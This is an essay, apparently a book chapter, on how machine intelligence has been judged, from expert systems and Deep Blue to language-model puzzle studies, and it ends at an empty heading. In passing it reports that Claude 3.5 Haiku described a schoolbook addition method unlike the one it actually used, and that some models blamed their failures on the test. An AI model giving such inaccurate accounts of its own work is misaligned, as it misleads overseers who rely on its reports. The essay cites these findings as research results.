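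Feigenbaum and colleagues described DENDRAL in terms of generality and expertness, which roughly match breadth and level. Generality is the range of problems a program will attempt, and expertness is how good its answers are and the resources they take. DENDRAL would attempt any problem in its very large domain. It rivalled the best chemists on some families of molecules, but in most of chemistry it performed "as a novice, or worse". By this definition of generality, a program that attempts a broad range of problems is general even if it solves them badly.

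In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) repeated and strengthened an earlier conclusion about problem-solving in general, drawn from DENDRAL. He argued that general problem-solvers are too weak to support high performance. Even humans, the best ones known, are weak outside their specialities, so a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. Feigenbaum argued that performance comes mainly from specialist knowledge, and that intelligent programs therefore "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

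The argument is persuasive if the aim is expert performance, but the chess master is a poor example of the weakness of general intelligence. A chess master who knows no algebra can still buy groceries, follow a conversation and learn algebra from a textbook. Feigenbaum compared people with the best specialist in each field, which leaves out the wide range of things nearly everyone can do passably.

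In Feigenbaum's experience, the knowledge that mattered was mostly good guesses and good practice, and experts could seldom state it unaided. A "knowledge engineer" had to extract it by working through cases with them. Feigenbaum gives the example of PUFF, which interprets lung-function tests and whose medical knowledge consisted of 55 if–then rules. Under one rule, there is strong evidence of emphysema if a patient has obstructed airways, gas passes poorly from the lungs into the blood, and two measurements of lung volume are too high. The engineers extracted the rules from 100 cases and tested them on 150 others. PUFF agreed with the expert in roughly 90% to 100% of these, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

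The work went quickly because the engineers reused the reasoning program from MYCIN, an earlier system that diagnosed bacterial infections. They deleted its rules about infections and put in rules about lungs. The same program chained the rules together in both systems, but neither system could do the other's job.

Researchers' opinions changed within a decade. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 people said DENDRAL sounded like good chemistry and asked what it had to do with AI. By 1977, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert were describing a paradigm shift in which the fundamental problem of understanding intelligence had become how to represent large amounts of knowledge. Companies adopted expert systems in the 1980s, but results soon fell short of expectations. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) blamed this partly on the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert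 system".

### McCarthy on common sense

An expert system could fail badly when a case required knowledge that its builders had not thought to include. In 1984, McCarthy gave the example of MYCIN, which would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then.

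In his 1986 essay, McCarthy traced such failures to the limits of what the rules could express. MYCIN had many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing an illness, but it could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, or any other process that takes time. McCarthy used canned food to illustrate a further limitation. A sealed container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and heat kills bacteria, so heating a sealed can will sterilise it. A person sees this at once, but a typical rule-based system could not infer it, because it could apply the definition only to particular bacteria that somebody had named, and nobody has a list of the bacteria in a can.

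McCarthy considered the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". One symptom was that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the whole program. Another was that nobody knew how to make a database of common sense that any program could consult, with facts about moving objects, families, and buying and selling. He thought the key was a language for expressing such facts, and he had been trying since 1958 to find one in formal logic.

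The obstacle was that general statements have endless exceptions. Birds can fly, but not penguins, dead birds or birds with their feet in concrete. Logicians had developed ways to say that a bird can fly unless something is abnormal. This helped, but McCarthy admitted that the database still seemed elusive. Whenever he and his colleagues settled on axioms, they could think of situations where the axioms did not apply. Even "the book is on the table" leaves unclear what may lie between the two, and how much gravity a spacecraft needs before "on" makes sense. McCarthy concluded that there is no most general context in which to state such facts once and for all.

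Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall in *DENDRAL* that the project's designers used detailed knowledge of a single task and sought generality by automating the acquisition of such knowledge. McCarthy was doubtful about the early attempts at machine learning that he knew of. In the 1950s, R. M. Friedberg had represented behaviour as a computer program and let the machine improve the program through random changes. A program can represent any behaviour, but Friedberg's machine learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

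McCarthy wrote that he might be discouraged from pursuing logic if other approaches were having significant success in achieving generality, but in 1986 they were not. Language models have since learned the sort of common sense he wanted from ordinary text, without anyone writing the axioms. This includes why canning works and why a bird in concrete cannot fly away.

### Which tasks are hard

GPS, DENDRAL and MYCIN did things that educated people find difficult, such as logic, chemistry and diagnosis. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many researchers assumed that once machines could solve these hard problems, seeing and common sense would be comparatively easy.

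In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox, although Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the same decade. Brooks joked that early researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", which excluded things a small child can do, such as telling a cup from a chair.

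Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, which now work so well that we do not notice how complex they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and with effort. On this account, the effort we feel reflects our evolutionary history and is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

Moravec's paradox is more reliable for correcting assumptions about which tasks are easy for machines than for predicting which tasks they will master first. Language evolved recently, yet for decades computers were far worse at it than at chess. Face recognition is ancient, and computers became good at it in the 2010s, well before they could write a decent essay. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict which tasks will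 be easy or hard. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, but people rarely discuss them.

The paradox undermines the inference, which many people made about chess, that a machine needs general intelligence to do a task just because people find it difficult.

### Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

Douglas Hofstadter made this inference explicitly in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that programs able to beat anyone at chess might exist, but that they would not be just chess programs. They would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one of them might respond to an invitation to play by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979.

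IBM's Deep Blue followed Shannon's plan of looking ahead and scoring positions. The 1997 version combined a 30-node supercomputer with 480 chips built only to play chess, and examined about 200 million positions a second. That was still too slow to examine every possible line of play, so it used a shortcut called alpha–beta search. Suppose it has already found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that another move allows a reply that wins a rook, it can reject that move without examining the other replies, because the opponent can always choose that one. Deep Blue also searched much further ahead along forcing lines, such as a series of checks or captures, than along quiet ones.

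Shannon's sample formula for scoring a position had only a few terms, while Deep Blue's had thousands, including terms for king safety, pawn structure and rooks on open files. The engineers tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, and added others to cover known weaknesses of computer players. They also stored standard openings, a database of grandmaster games, and perfect play for endings with only a few pieces. One description, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, compared the machine to a "turbocharged" expert system. The comparison holds for its chess knowledge, since experts had supplied it.

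Deep Blue played the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch 3.5–2.5.

Kasparov described his first game against Deep Blue in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. Deep Blue gave up a pawn to damage his pawn structure and open up the board, with no obvious way of winning the pawn back. He thought this was a wonderful and very human move, of a kind computers never made, and felt he could smell "a new kind of intelligence" across the table. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead to the recovery of the pawn, so for the machine it had not been a sacrifice. This reassured him, though he left open whether a move he would have made for completely different reasons was still intelligent.

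Kasparov's relief fits Turing's 1948 remarks about finding out a machine's rules, but it also had a practical reason. Knowing how Deep Blue chose its moves helped him guess how it would handle unfamiliar positions and where it would fail, at least until IBM improved it. Later in the match, he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue could not relate the new position to the similar ones in its database, so it had to start calculating, and it found no good plan. Kasparov thought a human opponent would have judged the change meaningless and carried on.

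### How the experts judged the machine

Hofstadter changed his mind after the first match, more than a year before Kasparov lost the second. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from February 1996, quotes him: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings. In 1979 he had considered chess a creative activity comparable to music and literature, but he now ranked those two above it because they involve emotion and mortality. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

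Hofstadter had a good reason to drop chess as a test of general intelligence, though he could be accused of moving the goalposts. He had explained beforehand that he thought only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and Deep Blue was plainly not one. His new claim about music and literature is weaker, because he had been wrong about what chess requires and gave no independent reason to trust the same kind of judgement about writing a symphony.

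Simon drew the opposite conclusion from the same games and was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he had expected it to win by considering only selected moves, as people do. He admitted that he had not foreseen how much brute calculation would contribute. But Deep Blue also recognised and discarded useless lines, so he thought it combined calculation and selectivity as a human player does, though in different proportions.

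Searle held that human intelligence requires consciousness and said that Deep Blue does not worry about its next move, so no chess result could have counted in the machine's favour by his criterion. He also considered chess mathematically trivial, since every position has a best move, and a machine that plays it better than people do was no more important to him than a pocket calculator.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review between the two matches. He pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer the most elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. The machine had proved Hofstadter's prediction literally false, but Davis thought the 1996 match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where his opponent was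 weak. The rematch removed that evidence. Davis had anticipated this, and held that whatever happened in chess, a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more adaptable than one who cannot.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, agreed with the sceptics that Deep Blue was not really intelligent but rejected their usual reason, which was that it searched blindly through millions of moves without understanding chess. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argued that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from smaller operations that are not themselves intelligent, as presumably happens with neurons in the brain. The computations of a truly intelligent computer, if one ever exists, would therefore look just as blind.

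He added that people have little idea how they themselves do things. A grandmaster's skill might come from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, but the grandmaster would notice only the right one coming to mind. If a computer did the same work and got the same result, we would no longer be impressed, because we could watch it check all 10,000.

McDermott counted Deep Blue's narrowness against it. The machine could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game it had just won. He considered the essence of intelligence to be breadth, the ability to react creatively to many kinds of situation. He ended by calling the machine "a 'little bit' intelligent", which is consistent with that view if breadth comes in degrees.

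McDermott used the same image as Hofstadter to make the opposite point. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. Both men agreed that Deep Blue could play chess well without using human methods. McDermott counted that achievement as thinking, whereas Hofstadter reserved the word for a particular way of achieving it. No further facts about Deep Blue would have settled the disagreement, because it was about what "thinking" means.

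Others proposed tests to replace chess. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and philosopher, argued in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that the true test is the ability to create, for instance by writing fiction. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo suggested a computer that plays Go, or one that can complete a tax return without triggering an audit.

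### General methods and narrow systems

The program that mastered Go and other game-playing programs of its time learned most of their skill. This requires a distinction between a general algorithm and a general trained system. An algorithm is general if the same procedure can produce competence at many tasks, while a trained system is general if one finished copy is competent at many tasks.

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. It received only the screen image and the score. A neural network estimated how much future score each joystick action would bring, and the program adjusted the network whenever the estimates proved wrong. On 29 of the games it reached more than three-quarters of a professional games tester's score, and on some it did far better. It scored zero on *Montezuma's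 Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

The researchers used the same learning method, network design and settings for every game, but they trained a new network from scratch for each one. A network that had mastered *Breakout* could not play *Pong*, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a bat. The networks also learned slowly, each training on the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

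DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. One neural network had learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions in their games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network estimated who was winning, and AlphaGo used both to decide which lines of play to explore. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Lee said he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. Kasparov had felt something similar about Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice until he learned how the program found it. Nobody could give Lee such a short explanation, because the judgement behind AlphaGo's move was spread over millions of numbers in a network.

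In December 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without using any human games. It began by playing randomly against itself. For each position, its network suggested promising moves and predicted the result, and a search used these suggestions to find better moves. The network then trained on the search's choices and the games' results. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better training data. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was playing chess better than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions.

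AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Simon had expected a program that searched selectively to become champion. AlphaZero did so sixty years later, but it had learned which positions to examine instead of relying on a theory of how grandmasters think.

DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The chess network could not play Go because its input did not fit a Go board. People still had to supply each game's rules and a way of encoding its board and moves, as Ernst and Newell had done for GPS.

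| Program | The same for every task | Separate for each task |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Means–ends analysis | States, operators and differences, which researchers wrote by hand |
| MYCIN and PUFF | The part that chains rules together | Rules from a human expert |
| Atari learner | Learning method, network design and settings | A trained network |
| AlphaZero | Learning method, search and overall network design | Game rules and encoding, which researchers wrote by hand, and a trained network |

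Learning the contents of the last column was a great advance by the standard of 1969, because it removed most of the human labour that had limited GPS and the expert systems. It also weakened the case for Newell's trade-off between power and breadth, since AlphaZero's general method beat specialised programs at their own games. But the method needed exact rules, no hidden information, a clear result and millions of games that the computer could play against itself, conditions that tasks such as preparing a tax return or holding a conversation do not meet.

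A person who learns Go after chess can still play chess. Training AlphaZero's chess network on another game would have tended to overwrite what it had learned about chess, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One way to avoid this is to train a single network on many tasks together, as DeepMind did with Gato in 2022.

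## Judging a machine by how it works, 1980–2026

Newell and Simon, Feigenbaum and DeepMind's researchers mostly judged their programs by what the programs could do. Around 1980 Searle and another American philosopher, Ned Block, argued that such evidence can never be enough, because a machine could behave exactly as an intelligent being would and yet have no intelligence. They thought we also need a mechanism criterion, based on how a system produces its behaviour. For decades the argument relied on imaginary machines. Language models made it partly experimental, because they can generate conversation about almost anything and researchers can examine their internal workings.

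### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block started by giving his opponents the strongest definition of intelligence he could find. Under it, a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. "Capacity" covers a paralysed person and someone playing dumb, since both could reply sensibly in other circumstances. The definition also needs no human judge, who might be easy to fool.

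He then described a machine with this capacity. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. With a longer list, it could pass a longer test.

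Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He answered the charge that he was changing the meaning of "intelligent" with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would think Jones a genius until we learned the method, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead. Block thought that the intelligence a machine showed would be its own, not its makers', if they had given it general methods of learning and solving problems.

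The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible exchanges of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of these exchanges are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10^100 exchanges would remain. Block noted that a table in the form of a tree saves a great deal of space, because it needs only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half the words, the tree has 10^50 branches, about the number of atoms in the Earth, for a conversation that takes less than a minute to read aloud. Block's rough figure for an hour's test, without the tree, was 10^1500.

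Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such an account. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding the condition that the machine avoid this kind of exponential explosion. Block replied that this condition concerns the machine's internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted his conclusion.

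This seems right if the dispute is about a definition. It matters much less to someone who, like Moor, treats conversation as evidence. If no table that could exist would sustain a long and open conversation, then such a conversation is good evidence that the machine is doing something other than looking up stored answers. Stored answers remain a serious worry only where the test is short or predictable.

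*Psychologism and Behaviorism* also leaves unclear what kind of processing intelligence requires. Block insisted that it need not resemble ours, since it would be chauvinism to call clever Martians unintelligent because their minds work differently. But he admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its processing.

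### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's 1980 argument excludes far more than look-up tables. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to work out which symbols to hand back when others come in, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and the symbols he returns as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

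Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man in Searle's room is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. This answer does not settle the matter, because it assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not, which the Berkeley reply denies.

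Others, at Yale, proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, to connect its symbols with things in the world. Searle pointed out that the man could run the robot too, without knowing it, because the camera would only send him more symbols. Another proposal was to simulate every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man doing this with water pipes and valves, and argued that the pipes would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. Some critics said that behaviour is our only way of knowing that other people understand. Searle replied that the question was what we mean when we say people understand, not how we know that they do.

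All these answers rely on a strong intuition that the man, or the plumbing, understands nothing. That intuition may be unreliable at the scale of a real system. A person working through a large language model's arithmetic by hand, at one operation a second, would need thousands of years to produce a single word, and few of us have reliable intuitions about whether such a long process could involve understanding.

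According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the target of Searle's argument is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what plays that role. This makes the argument much harder to test than Block's. Researchers could look inside a program and show that it is not a table of answers. But anything they found would be more program, and Searle had already argued that a program is not enough for understanding.

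### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper on the costs and biases of ever larger language models. It called such a model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. "Stochastic parrot" became the standard name for the view that language models only recombine what people have written.

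The description combines a claim about meaning, which is close to Searle's, with a claim about method, which can be tested. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested the claim about method in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of games, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. Legal moves in Othello depend on which discs the players have flipped, yet the network almost always predicted a legal move. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested the network on those games. It still almost always predicted a legal move.

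Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. Its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. Finally, they altered the first network's internal activity to match a board with one disc flipped, and its predictions changed to the moves legal on the altered board. This is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the network was using the internal board to choose its moves.

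But a network can also perform well with a poor model of its subject. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in New York until nearly all their directions were valid. The street map implied by those directions contained streets that could not exist, which an ordinary test of directions would not have revealed. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell to 67%.

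Other researchers tested for recitation by altering familiar tasks. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in ordinary notation but much worse in base 9, where the same method applies but examples are rarer. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Models often subtracted the five, and some lost as much as 65% of their accuracy. These results fit neither pure recitation nor a fully general method. GPT-4 could do some base-9 addition, which recitation alone would not allow, but a system using a fully general method should not have lost so much accuracy when the base changed.

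*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) takes a more drastic approach by making a model unlearn a well-known algorithm and then asking it to solve the problem that the algorithm solves. A small model that had unlearned Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes first tried a slower method, then proposed always going next to the nearest unvisited point. This is Dijkstra's central idea, but the model mistook it for an algorithm that solves a different problem. Without feedback from a program that checked the answers, models' attempts became shorter and vaguer each round, and some responses attributed the failures to the test.

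Roitblat predicted in 2025 that language models could not solve problems that require an insight and have no known answer. They have since solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in the training data. "Parrot" therefore no longer describes what the best models can do, although they may still recite where recitation is enough.

### Tracing intermediate steps

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They broke the model's internal activity into parts that each correspond to a recognisable idea, then followed how some parts activate others. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California,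 the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply recalled a stored association between "Dallas" and "Austin", the replacement would not have changed its answer in this way.

The same study found that the model planned ahead when writing rhymed verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before writing the second line, then wrote a line that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So a language model's choice of each word can depend on words it has yet to write, even though it produces one word at a time.

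The model's arithmetic was less like a person's. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined the results. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of its method. Tracing also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

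### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported study of the limits of such models. The researchers used puzzles because they suspected that models had already seen the problems in mathematical tests. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data.

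The researchers could make each of their four puzzles harder without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 7 moves for three disks and 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

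On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and with less text. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond some size, both kinds failed almost every time. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Even when given the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reliably make the 31 moves for five disks but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, which would be evidence that the models depend on familiar examples.

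The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had counted failures on these impossible puzzles against the models. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

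The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the Apple team dropped those puzzles from a revised version. The team noted that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Output limits explain less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. By Lawsen's own calculation, a limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves into the 255-move solution. The programs are weak evidence of reasoning because many textbooks contain solutions to the Tower of Hanoi.

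Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which avoided long answers, but the model still began to fail Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. It did solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which is easy despite its size because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

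### Which results still hold

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and reported sharp falls in success as the puzzles grew (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*). They reasoned that a system with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on pattern matching should fail abruptly.

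A formula in the same paper undermines this. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of completing a puzzle of L moves is about p^L. Since L roughly doubles with each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi, a small and constant error rate is enough to produce a collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
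| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |

A person who knew the algorithm perfectly but slipped once in a hundred moves would show the same pattern. Such slips would also explain why the algorithm did not help the models in the Apple study, if their difficulty was in carrying it out. A constant error rate does not explain everything in that study, because it would put the first mistake at about the same move with 12 disks as with 10, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake much earlier with 12.

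If slips are the main problem, checking each step should prevent most failures. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models complete the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model handled one move. The system sampled answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes, and discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as faulty formatting. If a model is right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 100 million moves, which gives a 99% chance of getting all million moves right. The researchers found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were sufficient. But people had divided the task into steps, so the result is evidence that the whole system can execute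 steps reliably, not that it can plan.

Newer models still fail abruptly on some puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on several kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 solved all five normal versions and none of the five hard ones. As difficulty rose, its output on a domino puzzle fell from about 40,000 tokens to 22,000, much as the Apple team had found, but its output on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 14,000 to 40,000. Longer reasoning does help in some settings. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning effort as with none, although the best models solved only 27% when asked directly.

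The limits have also moved quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they attempted from each of its benchmarks. In October Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of extremely hard sudokus, all of a set of hard "Snowflake" puzzles, and 26% of a set of mazes. These samples were smaller and may not match the earlier ones, but that is unlikely to explain so large an improvement. Opus 5.5 failed 23 sudokus, 14 of them because it reached its output limit, so Lawsen's explanation accounts for most of these failures, although it was mostly wrong about the models of 2025.

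The Apple study's general finding that success falls steeply as puzzles grow therefore still holds, at least when a model must write out every step unaided. The puzzle sizes at which models failed in 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026, and the results never supported some readers' conclusion that language models cannot reason.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to say. Someone who knows a grammatical rule may still break it when tired or distracted. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines. He argued that a machine's failure may reflect the way researchers tested it, and that a fair comparison must put people and machines under similar constraints. Image classifiers, for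 instance, have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label some patterns of visual noise as ordinary objects. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such images and asked them to guess the machine's label, they did much better than chance, so classifiers may see these images more as people do than their errors suggest.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that a bias towards human ways of thinking leads researchers to assume that a language model's failure always shows a lack of competence, and to dismiss its success when its method differs from ours. Andrew Lampinen's work on nested sentences illustrates the first error. Earlier researchers had concluded that language models handled these sentences worse than people, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, a large model made fewer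 errors than the people had.

Judging people and machines on equal terms can also weaken the case for machine intelligence. Roitblat notes that intelligence tests measure things that go together with intelligence in people, such as a large vocabulary, and rest on the assumption that the test-taker already has human intelligence. But a language model's vocabulary reflects its designers' choices. Roitblat also cites the College Board's figure that 20 hours of practice raises a score on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by 115 points. A model has had access to far more practice material than any student could memorise.

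A 2025 study by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Vafa, develops this into a general objection to giving models human exams. A few questions can reveal whether a student understands a concept because students misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. If a model can misunderstand it in ways that no person would, it might answer all those questions correctly without understanding. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. The models they tested correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

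The failure rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and may be much lower now. The argument about exams depends on how people behave, not on these rates. Teachers meet students who can define a term but can't apply it, so a fair test would also put both sets of questions to people.

The same comparison applies to the Tower of Hanoi. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), which welcomed the Apple study, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. It replies that we invented computers to handle long, tedious problems like this one, and that Simon had a program for it in 1957. It is reasonable to expect this of a computer, but doing so compares the machine with a specialised program instead of a person. Nearly everyone fails to match such a program, so a machine could also fail to match it and still have general intelligence.

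The Apple team refused to let models write programs, citing the Chinese room and comparing the models to students who must integrate by hand in an exam. This is fair if the people they are compared with also work unaided. The distinction is risky because anyone can excuse any failure by saying that the model had the competence but something got in the way. The excuse needs a testable prediction, such as that the model will succeed once it has examples, more room to write or a check on each step. *LEAD* (2026) diagnoses failures more precisely. It gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and has it write both the move and the resulting position, which shows whether it chose a bad move or lost track of the disks.

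### Whether mechanism can be a criterion

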